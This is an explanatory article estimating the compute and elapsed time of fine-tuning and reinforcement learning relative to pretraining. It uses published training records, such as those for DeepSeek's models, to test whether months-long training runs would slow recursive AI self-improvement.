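# The cost and speed of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

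## The claim that a better model takes months to train

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it takes about three months for the biggest models with known durations. Developers then adjust the weights further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These later stages have usually needed far less computing than pretraining, although developers have used a growing share of their training compute for reinforcement learning since 2024. The cost and speed of these stages matter to forecasts of AI progress because a common argument against rapid self-improvement is based on how long pretraining takes.

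### Seed AI and the reply from deep learning

The older picture of self-improving AI did not include a training run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, called his version a "seed AI", which an announcement of his on the Foresight Institute's website described as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined it more fully as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, in which each better version helps to make the next. He expected such a program to start out weak, improving small parts of itself against simple measures supplied by its programmers, and to take on larger parts as it grew more capable.

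Because the program edits the code it runs, it can use an improvement almost as soon as it finds one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought that AIs might go far past the human level "very quickly by the standards of human timescales". His reasons included self-improvement, added hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) argued that such a process should either stall or explode, and that progress at a human pace was very unlikely.

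Deep learning does not fit this picture well. The source code of a neural network is fairly short, and rewriting it does little to improve an existing model, because the model's ability is in its weights, which no programmer wrote. In the slides for a thesis defence on self-improving AI, Yang likewise assumes that the system's knowledge lies in its weights and that a resource-intensive pretraining phase put it there. If such a system discovers a better training algorithm, its own weights don't change, and somebody has to train a new model to benefit from it. Yudkowsky listed among the handicaps of human minds that people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. A language model seems to have roughly the same handicap with its weights.

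*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, examines the objection that having to retrain every generation from scratch might stop AI progress from accelerating, or badly delay the acceleration. Training a leading system took about three months when he wrote. Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration without preventing it. A longer Forethought paper names months of training per generation as one of two major obstacles to runaway improvement in AI software, along with the fixed amount of computing available for experiments.

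The months-long-training premise is the claim that AI self-improvement must be slow because each better model takes months to train. It bears on scenarios that people now take seriously. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one in which AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development, and within a few months produces the data and learning environments to train the next generation. Each cycle includes a training run, so it takes at least as long as that run.

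### Three readings of the premise

People who invoke the premise can mean quite different things by it:

- (a) Any change to a model's weights takes months.
- (b) Any large gain in general ability takes months.
- (c) Months remain the minimum even when research itself becomes much faster.

Reading (a) is the easiest to test, since a single useful update that finishes in a day refutes it. Few people would assert it outright, but it underlies the common idea that a model stays frozen until its next version arrives. Developers want to remove that limitation. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an on-stage interview that Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Axios calls this "recursive self-improvement", which is a much looser use of the phrase than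 Yudkowsky's, because a model could keep absorbing new facts for years without getting better at designing its successor.

Somebody who holds reading (b) can accept that quick updates exist, as long as they are narrow. On this view, fine-tuning might teach a model a house style or a new programming library, but broad ability has to wait for a new round of pretraining. A counterexample would therefore have to be a fast update that raises performance across many kinds of task, by an amount comparable to the step between one generation of models and the next. Forethought leaves the matter open. Its list of improvements that take effect without retraining includes better prompting, better use of tools and "perhaps also fine-tuning".

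Reading (c) concerns a future in which AI systems do most of the research, and it assumes that training runs can't be shorter than they are now. But developers choose the length of a run, and could shorten it by using more chips, or by using an algorithmic improvement to train faster instead of to train a more capable model. Forethought therefore considers runs of a month or less as an alternative to three months.

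Readings (b) and (c) could each be true without the other. Broad gains might need months of pretraining today but only weeks in a lab with much better algorithms, in which case (b) is true now and (c) is false. Or pretraining might stay at three months indefinitely while reinforcement learning on an existing model delivers large gains in two weeks, which would make (b) false.

Months of training per model also need not mean slow progress. Back-to-back runs of three months would still allow four generations a year. The premise limits how often a new generation can appear, but not how much better each one is, so someone who expects large jumps between generations could accept all three readings and still expect rapid change.

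### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

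Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining on a much smaller body of text, typically requests paired with example answers. The calculation for each token is the same, but there are far fewer tokens, so training takes less computation.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. Tests for a computer program, a checker for a mathematical result, or a second model that imitates human ratings then scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. One complete, scored attempt is called an episode. An episode can be a few hundred tokens long or involve hours of work on a piece of software. The developer pays both to produce the attempts and to train on them.

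A developer can repeat or interleave these stages, and usually saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from an existing checkpoint, whereas pretraining starts from random numbers and has to build up all of the model's knowledge. This is the basic reason to expect the later stages to cost less.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and elapsed time

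There are three common ways to say how big a training run was, and arguments about the premise often slide between them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Epoch AI's public database, *Data on AI Models*, takes this total from the developer's own publication where possible. Otherwise it gives an estimate based on either the model's architecture and training data or the hardware and the duration of the run. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. It measures cost, because a developer pays for a chip whether it is calculating or waiting for data. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of an update to its end, however many chips are used.

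Two equations connect them:

GPU-hours = number of chips × hours elapsed

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × the chip's peak operations per second × the fraction of that peak achieved

A training run that lasts 100 days on 1,000 chips uses 2.4 million GPU-hours. If 10,000 chips do the same work in 10 days, the run uses the same number of GPU-hours and FLOP, so finishing sooner saves no money. In practice the larger cluster probably costs somewhat more, because chips have to exchange results and more of them spend more time waiting. The number of GPU-hours can also change while the number of FLOP stays the same. If the chips run at half the fraction of their peak speed, the same work takes twice as many GPU-hours. A comparison between reinforcement learning and pretraining can therefore give one ratio in FLOP and another in GPU-hours.

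Real runs differ just as widely, so an update that needs few FLOP can still take a long time. In Epoch AI's table of training durations, Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 180 days. A production run on MegaScale, ByteDance's training system, used almost the same amount, 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 21 days. OpenAI Five, a game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning, used about a fifth as many FLOP as GPT-3 but trained for 296 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3.

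The claim that a better model takes months to train is about elapsed time. Cost matters indirectly, because it limits how many organisations can afford an update and how many versions a developer can try at once.

### How long frontier pretraining runs last

Six language models in Epoch AI's table took 10²⁵ FLOP or more:

| Model | Developer | Published | FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
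| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta AI | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

All six runs lasted between 89 and 104 days, even though the largest used about 32 times as much compute as the smallest. Grok 3 used roughly 17 times the FLOP of GPT-4 and took five fewer days. Over these two years, developers seem to have scaled up training by using bigger and faster clusters rather than by training for longer.

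Epoch AI left out models fine-tuned from existing base models, so the durations describe training from scratch, but the table does not split the days by training stage. Its last entry dates from July 2025, so it does not include the leading models of 2026. Three months is the best public figure, but it is more than a year old.

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, looked at 38 language models that ranked among the five largest when they were released. They found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The table above does not quite fit this trend. At that rate, GPT-4's 95 days would have grown to about 180 by the time of Grok 3, which took half as long. Much of the growth may have come early, between GPT-3's 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, though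 six runs are too few to be sure.

Developers have a reason to keep training runs well under a year. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a run that starts later on better technology can overtake one that started earlier. As a simplification, suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training *L* years before it, using the hardware and algorithms available at the start. If the useful computing that a given budget buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, the total useful computing done by the deadline is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), because a longer run has more training time but uses older technology. This total peaks at *L* = 1/*g*.

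Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. These give a *g* of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's reported 8.6 months, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation leaves out growth in budgets because a developer can probably add newly bought chips during a run.

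The 8.6 months is the longest worthwhile run, and the calculation sets no minimum. This maximum falls when research speeds up. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, it would be about 4.6 months by the same formula. This counts against reading (c), since faster research gives developers a stronger reason to keep runs short.

Whether developers can shorten training runs depends largely on chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so a developer who gives that up has to use more chips or accept a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The sequential nature of training may be a harder constraint. Each update to the weights builds on the one before, so beyond some point extra chips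 stop saving time. Forethought assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips, and concedes that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they cannot.

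## What each kind of weight update costs in principle

The amount of computation a training run needs depends mostly on how many weights the model has and how many tokens it processes, so anyone who knows both can estimate it before the run starts. Elapsed time is harder to estimate, because in reinforcement learning each step has to wait while the model generates its attempts.

### Six FLOP per weight per token

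When a language model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This calculation, the forward pass, therefore costs about 2 FLOP per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which traces the model's error back through the network. It takes two calculations at every layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the process can continue in the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that the training program can adjust them. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made this a standard rule:

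training FLOP ≈ 6 × *P* × *T*

Here *P* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *T* is the number of training tokens. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, *P* counts only the active ones. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active weight per token.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation through which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, attention increases a standard model's compute by a fraction of roughly *context length* / (12 × *width*), where the width is how many numbers represent each token. At a width of 8,192, attention adds a tenth for a text of 10,000 tokens and doubles the total for a text of 100,000. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, ignored attention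 because it typically made up less than 10% of the total compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps the 2 FLOP per weight for the forward pass and adds attention separately, which is safer for models that write very long answers.

### What LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and costs the full 6 FLOP. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights. Next to each weight matrix *W* it adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and trains only those. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from an AI company, derives the saving for a square matrix with *N* rows and *N* columns. Full fine-tuning does three things with such a matrix for each token:

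- It multiplies the input by *W*, which takes *N*² multiply-adds.
- It passes the error back through *W* to the layer before, which takes another *N*².
- It works out how to change *W*, which takes a third *N*².

LoRA still needs the forward and backward multiplications through the frozen matrix, because the signal has to cross it in both directions to reach the small matrices in other layers, but it skips computing the frozen matrix's weight gradient. The two thin matrices LoRA adds have *N* × *R* entries each, where *R*, the rank, is small, and training them takes 3*NR* multiply-adds apiece. LoRA's total is therefore 2*N*² + 6*NR*, compared with 3*N*² for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 2/3 + 2*R*/*N*. For a matrix 8,192 wide and a rank of 32, the ratio is 67.4%. Even at a rank of 512, it is 79%.

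LoRA cuts the arithmetic by a third, but it cuts memory use by much more. A model with 40 billion weights takes up 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. To train all of them, a developer typically also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, often at four bytes each, which adds 480 gigabytes. Before counting any working space, the model alone would just fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while training it would take at least seven. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, and that LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

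One server can also hold many sets of these small matrices in memory beside a single copy of the original model, so deploying an update can require only loading a fairly small file. In experiments on typical post-training datasets, Thinking Machines found that LoRA taught models as well as full fine-tuning did.

### One model and four training runs

A developer might pretrain a model with 40 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens. This would take 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure for Falcon-180B. The developer could then fine-tune the model on 1 billion tokens of example answers, with or without LoRA, or run reinforcement learning on 1 million episodes of 10,000 tokens each.

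| Training run | Tokens | FLOP per active weight per token | Total FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 6 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 billion | about 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 billion | 8 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 0.09% |

Full fine-tuning uses 1/15,000 as much compute as pretraining because it trains on 1/15,000 as many tokens. In reinforcement learning, generating each token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6, assuming that training uses every episode once. One episode then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and matching pretraining would take about 1.1 billion episodes.

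The figure for reinforcement learning is the least certain of the four. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass through a frozen reference copy of the model, which raises the figure from 8 FLOP to 10. Long episodes can raise the total more than this extra pass does. If each episode ran to 100,000 tokens, attention doubled the compute per token, and the reference pass were included, the million episodes would use about 2% as much compute as pretraining.

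A developer also pays for episodes that teach the model nothing. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and the training program compares their scores. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results when they dropped such problems from the calculation, although the developer still pays to generate the dropped attempts. They also got better results when they retired any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

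### Why generation takes more than its share of GPU-hours

A chip is much less efficient at generating text than at training. To produce each token, it has to read the model's active weights from memory, but it does only a little arithmetic with each weight. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. Generating many texts at once uses more of that capacity, because each reading of the weights serves all of them. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured a model with 7 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 chip and found that output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous texts, up to about 128. They treat a tenth of peak speed as typical for generation.

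Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100's peak, and achieves 40% of that in training and 10% in generation. Pretraining the example model then takes 2.5 million GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning run takes about 1,700 GPU-hours for training and 2,200 for generation, for a total of 3,900. Because generation uses the chips less efficiently, it accounts for a quarter of the run's FLOP but 57% of its GPU-hours. The RL share, which is the computing used for reinforcement learning divided by that used to pretrain the same model, is 0.09% in FLOP and 0.16% in GPU-hours.

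Practice seems to be similar. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Meituan uses to train its models, and puts generation at 50% to 80% of the time in each reinforcement learning step.

### Steps that wait for one another

About 1,160 of these chips would pretrain the example model in 90 days. If the same cluster could divide the later work perfectly, fine-tuning would take about nine minutes and reinforcement learning about three and a half hours.

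Fine-tuning can come reasonably close to its figure because the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of an example in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write the text, one token at a time. The training program then adjusts the weights, and the next step begins with new attempts from the adjusted model. Extra chips can produce more attempts at once, but they do little to finish any single attempt sooner.

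Suppose the developer divides the million episodes into 1,000 steps of 1,000 episodes each, run strictly one after another, and the model generates 50 tokens a second. An episode of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, so the 1,000 steps take at least 2.3 days, and most of the cluster is idle for most of that time. An episode of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes, so the steps take at least 23 days, however many chips the developer uses.

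A batch can't finish until its longest answer does. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of mathematics problems and in production. A batch in which answers typically run to 10,000 tokens may therefore include some of 100,000, and the whole cluster waits half an hour for them. Discarding unfinished answers saves time, but it biases training towards short answers and loses the long chains of reasoning that Hu and colleagues consider most useful for training.

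The time an update takes depends heavily on how many steps it needs. According to the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), strong gains often appear within ten steps, and a model can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps. Ten steps of 33 minutes each take under six hours. Khatri and colleagues ran one model for 7,400 steps. If each attempt were about 14,000 tokens long, their usual limit, and generated at 50 tokens a second, 7,400 strictly serial steps would take 24 days.

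None of these examples reaches three months, but training on tasks that make the model wait for the outside world could. If each attempt involves four hours of running software and reading the results, 1,000 serial steps take 167 days, longer than any of the pretraining runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with a known duration. Piché and colleagues note that, with plentiful chips, the speed of learning depends on how fast the model can generate and how long the environment takes to respond. Adding hardware therefore doesn't remove this limit for developers who want models to handle longer tasks.

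### Generating and training at the same time

Developers usually relax this limit by generating attempts asynchronously. Some chips in the cluster generate attempts continuously while the others update the weights. The training chips run each update as soon as they have enough finished attempts, even if longer ones are still in progress. Many updates can then happen in the time the longest attempt takes.

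In the system of Piché and colleagues, the chips generating answers pause briefly after each update to receive the new weights, then continue the same half-written answers. The beginning of a long answer may therefore come from a much older version of the model than its end. The maximum lag, in versions, is roughly the time to generate the longest answer divided by the time between updates. With 33-minute answers and one update a minute, the oldest tokens are about 34 versions out of date.

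Old attempts are less useful because the update rule is designed for attempts produced by the current model. It raises the probability of whatever worked, but the current model may no longer behave that way. The training program can correct for this by weighting each token by the probability that the current model assigns to it, divided by the probability that the older model assigned to it. When the two models differ greatly, a few very large weightings determine most of the update. Developers therefore cap the weightings, which makes the correction inexact.

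Developers usually limit the lag. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a tighter limit keeps the data fresher but makes chips wait longer. If attempts may be up to *k* updates old, roughly *k* updates fit into the time of the longest attempt, so the 23 days in the example fall to about 23/*k* days. Khatri and colleagues compared several limits on a model with 8 billion weights and found that a limit of 8 updates worked best, which would cut the 23 days to about three. *COPC* (2026) describes a correction method whose benefits persist at a lag of 64 updates. That lag would shorten the example run to about nine hours, provided that the training chips could complete each update in half a minute.

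Measured gains are much smaller than this. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics with 128 H100 chips and reached the same scores about twice as fast as with conventional training. They estimated part of the baseline by timing the conventional method on fewer chips and adjusting the result. The baseline also made 32 updates from each batch of attempts, so it already used stale data to save time. When they raised the number of updates to 64, training diverged.

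Hu and colleagues run several versions of the weights at once, so that a single version writes each answer from start to finish. They report up to 2.12 times the overall speed of synchronous training on public benchmarks, and the model learned just as well. *COPC* reports a speed-up of 1.7 times over a synchronous version of the same algorithm, but most of the other asynchronous methods it tested on search tasks collapsed late in training.

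Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, give a reason to doubt that accepting staler data speeds up training much. They studied GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights, varying the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. Eight times as many updates per refresh would then require steps about an eighth the size, so the weights would move no further in a given time. Asynchronous training would still keep the chips busy, and averaging over more attempts would reduce noise, but the serial limit would mostly remain.

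Song and colleagues used small models and plain GRPO, without the corrections for stale data that *COPC* and other recent methods add. It is unclear how far those corrections shift the boundary at the scale of a leading model. They also found that an unstable run can keep improving for some time before it collapses, and that a lower learning rate sometimes only delays the collapse. Success in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a faster set-up will stay stable over a long run.

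### How much an episode can teach

FLOP and days measure the compute and time an update takes, but they don't measure how much the model can learn from it. By one measure, the number of bits the model can learn, reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds.

In supervised training, which here includes pretraining, every token provides information. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, that token conveys −log₂ *p* bits. Thinking Machines estimates the average for typical datasets at around 1 bit per token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and receive one pass-or-fail grade at the end.

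Thinking Machines proves a version of this for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The update from one episode is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the weights that would make the attempt more probable. It depends on the model and the attempt, and has no connection to what the scoring rewards. The number, called the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than expected. Whatever the update reveals about the goal therefore has to come through the advantage:

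information per episode ≤ entropy of the advantage ≤ log₂(number of distinct values it can take)

With two possible values the limit is 1 bit, and with sixteen it is 4 bits. The limit does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the episode.

In the worked example, pretraining supplies up to 15 trillion bits, fine-tuning 1 billion and reinforcement learning 1 million. Per FLOP, reinforcement learning supplies about 13,000 times less information than pretraining. But a million bits can fit in a very small set of new weights. In one of its experiments, Thinking Machines counted 320,000 episodes and therefore at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest possible LoRA for that model had 3 million trainable weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million episodes, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results.

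A pass-or-fail episode gives at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, calculates how this amount changes with the model's success rate. At a success rate of 1%, an episode gives about 0.08 bits on average, and at 0.1%, about 0.01. By comparison, a supervised example gives about 10 bits if the model had assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.1%. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score, as Thinking Machines also points out. Developers therefore choose problems near the limit of what the model can already do.

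The argument assumes a policy-gradient method with a single score at the end of each episode. Thinking Machines acknowledges that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract far more information. A model that also learned to predict what its environment does next would gain information from every observation, whether or not the attempt succeeded. *bits per sample* also suggests scoring the intermediate steps of an attempt, or estimating the final score early to avoid generating the rest, but says these substitutes have so far been hard to build for language models.

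The figure of one bit per token for supervised training is less certain than it looks. It is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise the text, and much of that information is useless for anything else. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* checks whether a model could absorb information at that rate. It assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which leaves room for 3 bits per token. But this counts almost every digit of every weight as usable storage. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, which would leave room for only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still provide far more information per token than RL, but by a smaller factor.

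Bits from the two sources also differ in value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, which describes itself as speculative, argues that a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, whereas most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to any particular task. Its best evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning supplies information on every token. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that the reward is the only relevant information in an episode but is cleanly separated from the noise.

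This only partly refutes reading (b), the claim that any large gain in general ability takes months. A few million well-targeted bits, which could arrive within days, may be enough to make a model use what it already knows much more reliably, but they could not teach it a language or a new science from nothing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says that developers fill such gaps with "mid-training", in which the model predicts tokens as in pretraining but on text that resembles the tasks ahead. Mid-training uses the full 6 FLOP per weight per token. For the example model, mid-training on a trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifteenth of the compute used in pretraining, or about six days on the cluster that took 90 days to pretrain it.

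## What published training records show

Few developers publish the cost of their training runs, and most of those who do also release their models' weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published some of the most detailed figures. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, another 119,000 to extend the length of text it can handle, and 5,000 for all of its post-training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost $5.3 million and post-training $10,000. Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 chips, which could have supplied the GPU-hours for post-training in about two and a half hours.

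In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained from the same base model. R1-Zero's post-training was all reinforcement learning and took twenty times as many GPU-hours as V3's.

### Figures for nine models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the number of chips and the hours of training for R1-Zero and for R1, the more polished model that followed it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of chips and the days of training for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The GPU-hours in the table come from multiplying the two. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) lists GPU-hours by stage for Evon v3.3, which the company Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages.

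The other figures are less direct. The figures for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese company, come second-hand from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Epoch AI worked out the FLOP for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from details in the companies' reports. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives only a ratio, without stating its unit. A dash in the table means none of these sources gives the figure.

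| Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | RL share | Days of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours for all post-training | included at left | 0.2% of GPU-hours (all post-training) | — |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | same as V3 | none | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% of GPU-hours | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | same as V3 | 5,000 GPU-hours to make the examples | 41,000 GPU-hours for the model's own training | 1.5% of GPU-hours | 3.3 |
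| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | — | 140,000 GPU-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% of FLOP | — |
| Phi-4-reasoning | — | — | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% of FLOP | — |
| MiniMax-M1 | — | — | 258,000 GPU-hours | — | 21 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 1,040,000 GPU-hours | 37,000 GPU-hours for four trial runs | 113,000 GPU-hours for the last run | 11% of GPU-hours | about 5, then 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | — | — | — | over 10%, unit not stated (all post-training) | — |
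| Evon v3.3 | 35,000 GPU-hours, continued pretraining only | 17,200 GPU-hours | 763 GPU-hours | 2.2% of GPU-hours for continued pretraining | — |

The shares range from less than 0.01% to more than 10%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the developers counted, so ranking the models by share would mean little. DeepSeek's models are easier to compare because they have the same developer and closely related architectures. Post-training took 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for V3 in December 2024, and 5.5% for R1 in January 2025, including R1-Zero and the creation of training examples. For V3.2 in December 2025, post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. If V3.2's pretraining took about as many GPU-hours as V3's, its post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as V3's.

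*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes how the post-training budget was spent. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then wrote examples for a general model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. The 10% therefore seems to include fine-tuning and generating the examples, so the share spent on reinforcement learning alone may be lower. DeepSeek argues that open models lag behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers invest too little in post-training. V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning tests, but DeepSeek had also changed the attention mechanism and built over 1,800 training environments, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the extra compute. Developers of closed models also increased their spending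 on reinforcement learning in this period.

MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning took roughly 15% as many GPU-hours as the continued pretraining before it, if MiniMax trained as efficiently as DeepSeek. MiniMax had continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and M1 has about a quarter more active weights, so this would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours. The percentage would be lower if the existing model's original pretraining were included.

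### How much reinforcement learning went into R1

Two well-known estimates of the compute used for reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's reasoning models, relative to pretraining, differ by a factor of five. Early in 2025, before DeepSeek had released its GPU-hours, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's reinforcement learning had involved generating about 2 trillion tokens. This came to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of pretraining, and cost about $1 million. Later, Khatri and colleagues wrote that R1-Zero had used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, "3.75% of its pre-training compute".

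*DeepSeek-R1* includes enough training details to calculate the FLOP directly. For each update to R1-Zero's weights, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 updates, this adds up to 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that.

The average answer length is less certain. Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. After the first stage of reinforcement learning on R1, DeepSeek collected answers from the model as fine-tuning examples, which averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming. DeepSeek kept only correct and readable answers, so the average during training may have been higher. An average of 10,000 tokens for R1-Zero is probably somewhat high.

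V3 has 37 billion active weights. DeepSeek's method uses a reference copy of the model, so each token takes 10 FLOP per active weight. This gives:

R1-Zero: 5.3 million × 10,000 × 37 billion × 10 ≈ 2.0 × 10²² FLOP

Pretraining: 14.8 trillion × 37 billion × 6 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The RL share is therefore about 0.6% in FLOP. Other assumptions and other ways of counting give these results:

| What is counted | Amount | Share of V3's pretraining |
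|---|---|---|
| R1, early estimate of 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% of FLOP |
| R1-Zero, every answer at its length limit | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP | 2.4% of FLOP |
| R1-Zero, average of 10,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6% of FLOP |
| R1-Zero, average of 6,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.4% of FLOP |
| R1-Zero, chip time | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% of GPU-hours |
| R1, chip time for its own training | 41,000 GPU-hours | 1.5% of GPU-hours |
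| R1-Zero, R1 and the making of examples | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% of GPU-hours |

These calculations leave out attention, which would raise the FLOP figures somewhat, most of all near the length limits.

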